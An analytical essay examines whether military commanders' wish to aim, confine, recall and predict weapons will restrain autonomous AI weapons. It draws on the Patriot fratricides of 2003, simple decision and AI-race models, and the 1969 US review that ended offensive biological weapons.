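# Commanders' demand for controllable weapons and whether it restrains military AI

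## What the control argument says

Military commanders usually want weapons that they can aim, confine, stop and predict. According to the control argument, this interest will make armed forces insist on tightly bounded artificial intelligence (AI), regardless of ethical or legal requirements. A bounded weapon has firm limits on the targets it may attack, the area and time in which it may operate, or the actions it may take.

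The argument relies on historical precedent, mainly that of biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, renounced them for the United States because germ warfare "has massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". People who apply this precedent to AI argue that an epidemic does not stop at the front line, and that a machine whose behaviour nobody can foresee may not either. They conclude that officers who had no use for biological weapons will have no use for such machines.

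Specialists on autonomous weapons broadly accept that commanders want weapons they can control. Horowitz and Scharre write in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that militaries "generally have no interest in developing weapon systems that they cannot control". The political scientist Frank Sauer writes in *Stopping Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons have a mixed reputation among armed forces because of the operational risks, though one might expect armed forces to welcome them without reservation.

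Whether the conclusion follows is a separate question. If it does, officers' self-interest already provides much of the restraint that campaigners want from a treaty. *Terminating the Terminator*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, concedes that no military leader wants war to spread beyond human control, but also complains that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons amount to a plea for civilians not to regulate them.

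### The argument as a chain

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A commander needs control over the weapons that his or her force uses.
2. An AI weapon without tight bounds denies the commander that control.
3. The commander therefore objects to the weapon.
4. The objection changes what the force buys, approves or uses.

The argument needs all four steps to hold. For example, an officer who complains about a weapon but still has to use it has restrained nothing. Moderate doubt about each step therefore adds up to serious doubt about the whole argument. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

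### What control consists of

Control over a weapon consists of four separate abilities: directing it at a chosen target, limiting where and when it acts, recalling it, and foreseeing what it will do. Recalling a weapon means stopping it, disarming it or bringing it back after its release. Foreseeing what it will do depends on its predictability, which is how well its users can say beforehand what it will do in the conditions it will meet.

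Weapons often offer some of these abilities without the others. A soldier can aim a rifle accurately but cannot stop or redirect the bullet after firing. Horowitz and Scharre use this fact to argue against a proposal that attackers must always be able to suspend or abort an attack, which would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. They hold that a trained operator has effective control of a "fire and forget" missile, even though nobody can recall it, because the operator can predict how it will behave in a given environment and knows its limits.

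Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines effective control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict its behaviour accurately, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it departs from the operator's intent. The damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it goes uncorrected. A toaster that fails unattended burns some bread, while a weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

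The control argument depends on which ability commanders are supposed to insist on. If they insist on being able to recall a weapon, archery and gunnery are counterexamples, because arrows and shells can't be called back. If they insist on foreseeing what it will do, AI looks like a harder case than a missile, since its software may meet situations its testers never imagined. On a looser reading, they insist only that the weapon serve their intentions. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, describes in *Command Responsibility* how the American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" and focused instead on whether machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. By that standard, a weapon that picks its own targets could be satisfactory, provided it picks the ones its commander would have wanted.

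### Autonomy and the kinds of harm

The standard definitions of autonomy come from the US directive on autonomous weapons, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select targets and engage them (use force against them) without further action by an operator. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U attack drone in these terms, as reportedly able to perceive, select and strike targets without a radio link. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person watches them work and can step in.

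An autonomous weapon can still be under human control. The crew of an air-defence battery in automatic mode lets the system select targets but can switch it off. By contrast, a pilot who fires a guided missile at one chosen aircraft may be unable to recall it, even though the missile is only semi-autonomous.

Failures of control often lead to an unintended engagement, the use of force against something the operator did not mean to attack. It may be fratricide, the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* recounts how an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. Blowback is harm that a weapon's effects do to the side that used it, as when the wind carries gas back over the troops who released it. It can occur even when the weapon hits exactly what its user aimed at.

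Fratricide and blowback harm the commander's own side, so any commander has strong reasons to avoid them. Commanders have a weaker and more variable interest in avoiding unintended engagements that kill civilians or sailors from a neutral country, because that interest depends on whether the deaths bring escalation, punishment, bad publicity or private remorse. An armed force could therefore be very strict about a weapon's ability to recognise friendly vehicles and rather relaxed about its ability to recognise an ambulance.

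### Limits that commanders set and limits built into machines

One of the two different arrangements called "bounded" is the commander-set limit, a restriction on a weapon's time, area, targets or actions that the commander chooses and can change. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, choosing when to turn them on, and turning them off when the situation no longer suits their use.

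A built-in limit is a restriction that engineers design or train into a system and that holds even when the user orders otherwise. For example, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon stops the crew from arming it until someone higher up releases the code, however urgent the crew thinks the situation is.

The control argument supports the first arrangement much better than the second. A commander who wants to control a weapon wants to decide its limits, and would see a machine that refuses an order as one that does not do what it is told. The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart from outside. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. That limit belongs to the commander if a unit can change the setting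 in the field, but it is built in if only the manufacturer can change it.

### Where the chain can break

Horowitz and Scharre qualify their remark about uncontrollable weapons. They say that tolerance for risk varies with a military's culture and strategic position, and that the desire for an advantage could push armed forces towards weapons that diminish human control, especially if they feel threatened or fear that rivals are moving ahead. Defense One lists practical pressures as well: missiles can arrive faster than people can react, enemies jam radio links, and signals travel badly under water. In any of these situations, a commander may need a working weapon more than control over it.

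The claim that unbounded AI denies commanders control can also fail. If such systems become predictable enough, commanders may see no reason for tight bounds. Or the loss of control may harm only people outside friendly forces, so commanders keep the protection from fratricide that they care about most.

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can object to it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that expertise may move from armed forces to commercial companies and leave governments with compromised and unsafe autonomous systems. Those forces may then not know enough to object. Officers may also react in opposite ways to losing responsibility. Defense One points out that when a machine chooses the targets, the engineers and programmers answer for the choice, and an officer could fairly say that an unexpected attack was not his or her fault. Some officers will see this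 as an assault on their profession, while for others it removes a reason to worry.

Finally, officers do not always get to decide. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, June 2026) reports that the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov summarises in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and any refusal of a request must include a signed explanation and go to a joint task force. The memorandum concerns counter-drone systems and does not change the existing rules on their operational use, so it proves little about autonomous weapons in general, but it shows how an administration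 can make objecting harder without forbidding it.

Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office will recommend where the money for autonomy goes. The office will also test a buying process that connects operators with developers and manufacturers, which could let officers with doubts raise them.

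### Other reasons for restraint

A wish for control is only one possible reason for a force to forgo a weapon. The force may be obeying the law, its members may find the weapon repugnant, or it may fear retaliation in kind. The weapon may cost too much or work badly, or civilian leaders may have ordered the force to give it up. Several causes can also combine. The case study *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2013) traces the 1969 decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors together.

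Three pieces of evidence help distinguish these explanations: who objected, on what grounds, and whether they still objected when the force badly needed the weapon.

| Explanation | Who objects | On what ground | What happens when the need is great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Officers who would have to use the weapon | They cannot aim, confine, stop or predict it | The objection lasts until someone makes the weapon controllable |
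| Law | Legal advisers, diplomats | A treaty or the laws of war forbid it | The objection lasts as long as the force respects the rule, even if the weapon is fully controllable |
| Moral revulsion | The public, politicians, some officers | It is cruel or dishonourable | The objection applies to controllable versions too, though war may wear it down |
| Fear of retaliation | Political leaders, war planners | The enemy would reply in kind | Restraint ends if the enemy cannot reply or has already used the weapon |
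| Cost | Budget officials, competing branches | The money buys more elsewhere | Restraint ends when the weapon becomes cheap |
| Poor performance | Users, weapons analysts | It does the enemy too little harm | Restraint ends when the weapon becomes more effective, even if it is no easier to control |
| Civilian orders | Presidents, ministers | Any of the above | Restraint ends when the order changes, and officers may have wanted the weapon all along |

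Lack of control and poor performance are the hardest explanations for restraint to separate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of AI with earlier arms control, combines them. It argues that restraint came easily with chemical and biological weapons because they were unreliable, hard to control and often ineffective, and so had little strategic value, whereas AI has extreme military and economic value. If that explanation is right, the biological precedent reveals little about a weapon that is both hard to control and very useful. Weapons that became more effective while remaining just as hard to control would be a better test. If commanders kept refusing such a weapon, that would support the control argument.

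States' behaviour under pressure deserves more weight than their peacetime declarations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites the rules on submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas from the turn of the twentieth century, which states sincerely wanted but could not keep to in wartime. It also cites restraint that lasted without a formal agreement, such as that on neutron bombs. A restraint that survives a war is not necessarily the result of commanders' demand for control, because fear of retaliation can also sustain it. The reasons given for the restraint and the identity of those who objected to the weapon must also support that explanation.

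### The evidence and its weaknesses

The control argument depends on how much commanders want to keep control of their weapons compared with how much they want to win. Theory can establish that they have a motive to keep control, but not its relative strength.

Historical records come closer to that, but officials choose what to write down and governments choose what to release. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes two copies of the main 1969 policy review because the government blacked out different passages in each. Wampler also notes that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions the decision in his memoirs. Armed forces have also rejected few weapons, so misreading a single case can distort the conclusions.

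Directives and doctrine are public and precise, but they record what an institution is willing to promise, and practice may differ. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, examine military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran and conclude that human oversight satisfies the requirement of a "human in the loop" in name, but that incentives, political pressure and automation bias (the habit of accepting what a machine suggests) undermine it. Surveys and experiments get answers from officers directly, but an officer loses nothing by turning down a hypothetical weapon.

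Evidence about what the technology can do, or soon will, comes largely from interested parties. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) criticizes blanket pessimism about such weapons, but it endorses the complaint that optimistic predictions almost always come from companies with money at stake.

The weapons that forces field are the best evidence of what commanders accept, but they are also the easiest to misdescribe. According to Just Security, contractors use whatever terms win contracts. After a 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating fighters autonomously. The manufacturer denied this and maintains that a human operator carries out such strikes. Either account could be true of the same drone, depending on how its users set it that day.

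## Why a commander might accept a weaker weapon to keep control

Commanders give up range, speed or firepower to keep control because a weapon they lose control of can kill their own troops, disrupt the plans of neighbouring units, start or widen a war, or leave them accountable for something they did not decide.

Scharre illustrates the danger to friendly forces by comparing two weapons that attack enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy drone can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. If both had a fault that made them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, a HARM could hit a friendly radar only if one lay within its narrow field of view during its short flight, and the crew could stop firing after the first mistake. A Harpy would have far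 more time and ground in which to find a friendly radar, and the crew might be unable to recall those already in the air. A commander who chooses the HARM gives up the ability to destroy radars in unknown positions but greatly reduces the worst damage a fault could do to friendly forces.

Units also need to know roughly what other units will do. A weapon that ignores commands would disrupt operations even if it never fired, because everyone else would have to stay out of its way. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog and to an accidental minefield that covers a very wide area.

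The U.S. Army reacted to such a danger in 2003 by restricting its Patriot missile batteries. Sixty batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. On 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-seeking missile. The system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and the operator approved the shot. The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days after the first shooting, a battery picked up a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to ready, which in its automatic mode amounted to an order to fire, and the missile hit an American F/A-18.

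The Army accepted weaker air defence to regain control when it issued the standby order, as one would expect from the control argument. But this limit, set by commanders, failed because the operators did not understand what their own switch would do.

Escalation matters most before a war has started. Commanders don't send a Harpy on patrol, because launching one is a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol during a crisis, and if it selects its own targets, it may start the shooting. Two such systems could also react to each other faster than people can follow. Defense One cites the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs drove the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices plunge, and the article proposes that people play the same role for autonomous weapons.

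Responsibility gives commanders a personal stake in keeping control. In *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), written at the Naval War College, US Air Force major John Heins grants that commanders are right to be wary of losing control because they are ultimately responsible for every action under their command. This motive is less dependable than the others because some officers would welcome less responsibility.

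### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Testing reduces these dangers but can't remove them. Scharre bases this claim on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and where one failure quickly leads to the next. He calls them "normal" because, however rare, they will happen if the system runs long enough.

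Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that should have been open was closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A second valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

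Modern weapons are similarly complicated, and they also face an enemy who is looking for faults. In some cases rigorous testing has reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would still contain at least 2,000 errors. Not all of them matter, but it's hard to know in advance which ones do. On the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, all the onboard computers on eight of the fighters failed as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had missed.

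Copies of the same software also share its flaws. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but thousands of identical weapons could. Suppose a force has 100 weapons, each with a 5% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about five weapons fail, and the chance that 20 or more fail together is roughly one in ten million. If all 100 share one flaw, there is a 5% chance that every weapon fails. The average is five failures in both cases, but a commander who could absorb five failures and not a hundred will give up a lot of performance to avoid the shared flaw.

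The US Navy's submarine service shows that strict procedures can help. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, before introducing a safety programme called SUBSAFE. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that it had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that whole armed forces, in many countries, could match one specialised community. He also concedes that weaker states, or those whose survival is at stake, may "quite logically" accept bigger risks. He gives commanders good reasons for caution but does not predict that all of them will be cautious.

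### Delegation and monitoring

A commander who releases an autonomous weapon is delegating, and Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, sets out a theory of delegation in armed forces. He treats the government as a principal, who gives orders, and the armed forces as its agent, who may have aims of their own. The agent's obedience depends partly on whether the principal is likely to notice and punish disobedience. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which summarises the theory, explains that the more resources monitoring takes, the less closely the principal will monitor. Feaver calls it "shirking" when the military pursues its own goals instead, whether through open disobedience, foot-dragging or leaks to the press.

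*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes delegation as a chain in which the public delegates to the government and the government to the military. Feaver writes about people, but we could extend his reasoning to treat the commander as the principal and the weapon as the agent. A lieutenant who loses radio contact still knows that a court martial is possible. A machine does not fear punishment, so the commander has to rely on monitoring it and on what testers learned beforehand. If the enemy jams communications, the commander can rely only on the testing. This is a strong reason for tight bounds on any weapon that may lose contact. But a simple targeting program has no career or reputation to protect, so its failures come from error and not from shirking.

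The theory also applies to the last step of the control argument, where officers' objections change what the force does. Officers who distrust a weapon that their government wants can stall, provided nobody notices or minds. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires signed explanations for refusals, which makes stalling easier to notice. The same problem arises in reverse when the government wants restraint and the commander does not. If the commander can change a weapon's settings in the field, civilian officials may find it hard to check what the settings were.

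### Who relies on the argument and who rejects it

Specialists who use the control argument tend to qualify it, as Horowitz and Scharre do. In his later paper, Scharre advises commanders that the military necessity of autonomous weapons must be "quite high" to justify their risks. A version of the argument also exists for biological weapons. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the claim that states have rarely used them, despite a weak treaty, because the user is quite likely to become infected.

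In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Curtis Michael, another US Air Force major, recommends the military doctrine of mission command, under which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to choose the method. He wants the commander to remain the ultimate decision-maker and thinks trust between people and machines will decide how useful the weapons are.

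Heins draws a much bolder conclusion from the same doctrine. Once commanders have a trustworthy way of giving a machine its mission, he argues, the United States must remove the human from the decision, or it will probably face more effective weapons in war. His historical parallel is an 1893 battle in Rhodesia, where a British detachment of 300 with five machine guns fought off thousands of Matabele warriors. European officers still held to older ideas of war until 1914. Heins expects some adversary to automate killing to act faster than American officers can react, after which the United States would have "no choice" but to do the same. He would begin with defensive weapons, which he thinks are easier to accept politically.

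Heins describes the change as an evolution in how commanders exercise control, through the instructions they give beforehand, and not as giving it up altogether. Of the four abilities that make up control, he would give up recall and rely on foresight. Complicated software weakens foresight too, so this is the most doubtful part of his case. He also had no example of a state using a drone swarm in battle, so the advantage he feared was a forecast. His paper is one student's opinion, but it suggests that commanders in 2018 were reluctant to loosen control, since otherwise he would have had little reason to urge them to do so.

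### A worked example

These positions differ mainly over how much a bound weakens a weapon, how much harm it prevents, and whose harm counts. A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose an unbounded weapon has a military value of 100 and a 5% chance of an unintended engagement that does 1,000 units of harm to its own side. A bounded version has a value of 80 and a 1% chance of the same accident. Expected harm is the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it does, so it is 50 for the unbounded weapon and 10 for the bounded one. Bounding the weapon reduces its military value by 20 but its expected harm by 40, so a sensible commander would choose the bounded version even without legal or ethical reasons to do so.

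The commander accepts a bound if the military value lost is less than the reduction in accident probability multiplied by the harm the commander counts. Changing any one of these quantities can reverse the choice, as the table shows.

| Case | Unbounded weapon | Bounded weapon | Cost of bounding | Harm avoided | Commander's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 − 50 = 50 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 | 40 | Bounded |
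| Jamming makes bounding cost 70 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 | 40 | Unbounded |
| Commander believes the unbounded risk is 1.5% | 100 − 15 = 85 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 | 5 | Unbounded |
| Harm falls on others and the commander ignores it | 100 − 0 = 100 | 80 − 0 = 80 | 20 | 0 | Unbounded |

Jamming matters because a common bound requires a person to approve each target by radio. If the enemy cuts the link, as both sides try to do in Ukraine, a weapon that waits for approval may do nothing. The choice reverses once the loss from the bound exceeds 40. Commanders can sometimes reduce that loss. Scharre suggests that people in nearby vehicles could approve targets over short-range links that are hard to jam. He also describes three settings for a drone that loses contact. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use force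 to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets.

A commander who mistakenly believes the risk is 1.5% expects a value of 85, but if the true risk is 5%, the weapon is worth only 50, which is less than the bounded version. Such commanders harm their own side while trying to protect it. The break-even point is 3%, so even a small error can lead to the wrong choice. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The loss of Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, suggests that the engineers were closer. Small probabilities can also mislead commanders when a weapon has many opportunities to fail. A 1 in 10,000 chance of shooting a friendly aircraft in each encounter would mean about 100 shootings over a million encounters.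 Commanders can also overestimate the risk, particularly after a memorable accident.

In the last case, the harm falls on foreign civilians, or on a later government that faces the resulting hostility. A commander who ignores such harm has not misjudged the weapon, so better testing will not change the decision. Only law, orders, conscience or the prospect of punishment can. Ignoring part of the harm can be enough to change the choice. The two weapons are equally attractive to a commander who counts 500 of the 1,000, so bounding the weapon is no longer worthwhile to the commander if more than half of the harm falls on people he or she disregards.

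Making a weapon safer can also lead to more accidents. Suppose engineers cut the unbounded weapon's accident risk from 5% to 2.9% and leave the bounded version's at 1%. The unbounded weapon is now worth 71 and the bounded one 70, so the commander switches to the unbounded weapon. The chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2.9%, although neither weapon has become less safe.

### Adding a rival

When a commander has a rival, restraint also raises the risk that the other side wins, and that risk can outweigh even the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds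 with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and lower safety then reduces its payoff by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

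With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is one half. With four teams, it is three quarters. If the two teams have half as much enmity, they choose full safety. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's.

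Every team in this model knows that the disaster would harm it too. If rivals cut safety anyway, self-interest alone does not guarantee restraint, even among commanders who fear blowback. Whether rivals cut safety depends on how hostile they are and how much the extra risk helps them win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the idea to two states racing for a military technology and allow for luck. In their model, the race's decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance improves the chance of victory. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds. They also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities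 is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

Which side takes more risks also depends on who is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap means more risk when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this with human players. Participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also based their choices on the opponent's earlier choices. Because no lives were at stake in the game, the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in war.

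Other models leave more room for restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that share a risk of disaster, and find that a low risk sustains endless racing while a high risk rules it out. Restraint also depends on who suffers. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a setback strikes only the player who ignored safety. Fratricide is closer to this case than to a shared disaster, since a careful commander avoids most of it whatever the enemy does. Rivalry should therefore weaken protection for friendly troops more slowly than protection against dangers that the enemy may cause anyway.

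All these models concern the development of a new technology, and most assume one large prize. Ordinary battles are rarely that decisive, and a force that cuts corners on its weapons has to keep using them afterward. The models therefore probably exaggerate the pressure on commanders in a limited war, though they may describe a fight for national survival quite well.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

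If commanders weigh control against military value in roughly this way, several things should follow:

1. Armed forces should readily accept weapons that they cannot recall, provided they can foresee what the weapons will do. Widespread refusal of such weapons would mean that recall matters more than the model allows.
2. Bounds should loosen where they cost most, which means under jamming, against very fast attacks and in forces that are losing. A force that kept tight bounds on a highly useful weapon in those conditions would be strong evidence for the control argument.
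3. Protection for friendly troops should be stricter than protection for civilians, unless law or political pressure closes the gap.
4. Forces should tighten their rules soon after an accident that kills their own people and relax them after a long period without one, even if the true risk has not changed.
5. Commanders should welcome limits that they can adjust and resist limits that they can't. Senior leaders may still want built-in limits on weapons in the hands of their subordinates, as with coded locks on nuclear weapons.
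6. Hostile rivals who believe that a small advantage will be decisive should loosen their bounds together, even when both would suffer from an accident.

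## Biological and chemical weapons: who called them uncontrollable

According to records of the review behind Nixon's November 1969 decision on biological weapons, scientists and civilian officials doubted that anyone could control these weapons, while the senior officers who took part wanted to keep them. This fits badly with the argument that commanders' demand for control restrains weapons, though Nixon's own words that month seem to support it strongly.

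By then the US Army's Chemical Corps ran its biological weapons programme from a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site at Dugway in Utah and a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The plant made the agents and loaded them into bomblets, bombs and spray tanks, Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan write in their case study of Nixon's decision, published by National Defense University Press in 2009. Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, lists the Army's stock in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's history *The Biology of Doom* in Issues in Science and Technology. It included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, both lethal, and three microbes meant to make people too ill to fight, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. The Army also had two toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

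### A review that began with politics

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969. He told Kissinger that he was worried about the organisation of the chemical and biological programmes, national policy on them, and public perception of them. He had reason to worry about public perception. In 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway had gone wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The United Nations was discussing a ban, and critics at home and abroad attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) assigned the study to an interagency group and asked for a report by 5 September.

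Congress acted before the report was finished. In July a leak of nerve agent exposed American soldiers on Okinawa. In August Laird accepted Senator Thomas McIntyre's amendment, which cut off money for open-air tests of lethal agents in the United States unless the government certified them as vital to national security and notified Congress. The amendment also stopped the purchase of any delivery system designed specifically for chemical or biological agents. In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, which collects the declassified papers, Mauroni (2014) judges that the government ordered the review for political rather than practical reasons.

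Experts inside the government disagreed about whether the weapons worked. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists, and the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, whose civilians compared the costs and benefits of weapons, both found biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable. But a Defense Department paper that reflected the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) described them as reliable and controllable, and recommended keeping and even expanding the programme.

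Tucker and Mahan report that Laird withdrew this paper. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, summarises a memorandum in which Laird asked for the views of all interested parts of his department and wanted to be consulted as it prepared its papers. He might well have withdrawn a paper that gave only one view, but the summary does not mention that he did.

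Wampler records that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had little use. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, passed on the advisory committee's recommendation to renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. He also advised publicizing the decision widely to overcome public cynicism about government policy on the subject.

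### What the officers wanted

On 30 October officials met in the White House Situation Room to review a draft of the report. According to the minutes, which Mauroni reprints, Kissinger asked Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy of the Joint Staff whether the Joint Chiefs favoured keeping a full biological capability, including lethal agents. Vannoy said yes. Two weeks earlier General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, had told Laird that the chiefs opposed a promise never to use the weapons first and wanted vigorous research into both attack and defence.

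Vannoy gave two main reasons. A stringent nuclear arms treaty might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. American forces might also want to take an island without killing its inhabitants, and they had an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days and keep people ill for a week or more. Kissinger asked whether it would kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that some would die, possibly children, the elderly and the sick, but said killing was not the weapon's primary purpose.

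Kissinger also raised the problem of control, asking whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that "the population could be prepared". He did not give the far better answer, that none of the agents in the American stock passed readily from one person to another.

Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, was the main sceptic in the discussion. He thought the military would rarely choose biological weapons because they took days to act and people's responses to them varied. He preferred the idea of a chemical incapacitant, if a good one could be developed, because it would act quickly and predictably and would not be contagious. The control argument would lead us to expect these objections from commanders, but here they came from a civilian scientist.

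Some officers had confidence in biological weapons. Wampler cites J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had headed the programme and who claimed in 1964 that the United States could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union. Rothschild had a professional stake in these weapons, and infantry or air force officers may have cared less for them. But his claim shows that a professional soldier who knew the weapons well could imagine using them on an enormous scale.

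### The final arguments and the decision

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's revised report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the National Security Council in November. It gave three arguments for keeping lethal biological weapons: they might deter an enemy from using similar ones, the United States could not rebuild the capability in time once it was gone, and keeping it cost very little.

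The authors' first objection was that control over the area a biological agent would affect was uncertain. They added that the United States did not seem to need such weapons to deter a biological attack on its cities, and that keeping them would restrict its choices in arms control. A footnote qualified the first objection, stating that the agents required large safety zones but that tests suggested users could control them in anything short of a strategic attack. The footnote thus kept a weaker form of the claim in the paper that Laird is said to have withdrawn.

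Nixon heard the arguments on 18 November. He opened by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said the government had little real knowledge of it.

| Adviser | What he wanted | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| General Wheeler, for the Joint Chiefs | Keep the stockpile and the ability to produce more | Deterrence; a cost of about $7 million a year; no way to verify what an enemy had |
| Laird, secretary of defense | Renounce the weapons and keep defensive research | They did not deter anyone, and opposition to them was endangering chemical weapons |
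| DuBridge, science adviser | Did not rate the weapons' military value highly | Perhaps two weeks of incubation and two more to retaliate; nobody knew how an agent would spread or whether it would start an epidemic |
| Philip Farley, arms control agency | Limit the programme to research | It would allow the government to consider a British proposal for a treaty |
| Kissinger, national security adviser | Defensive research, with enough offensive work to avoid surprises | Nuclear weapons already deterred attack; control and effectiveness were uncertain; first use could lead to escalation |

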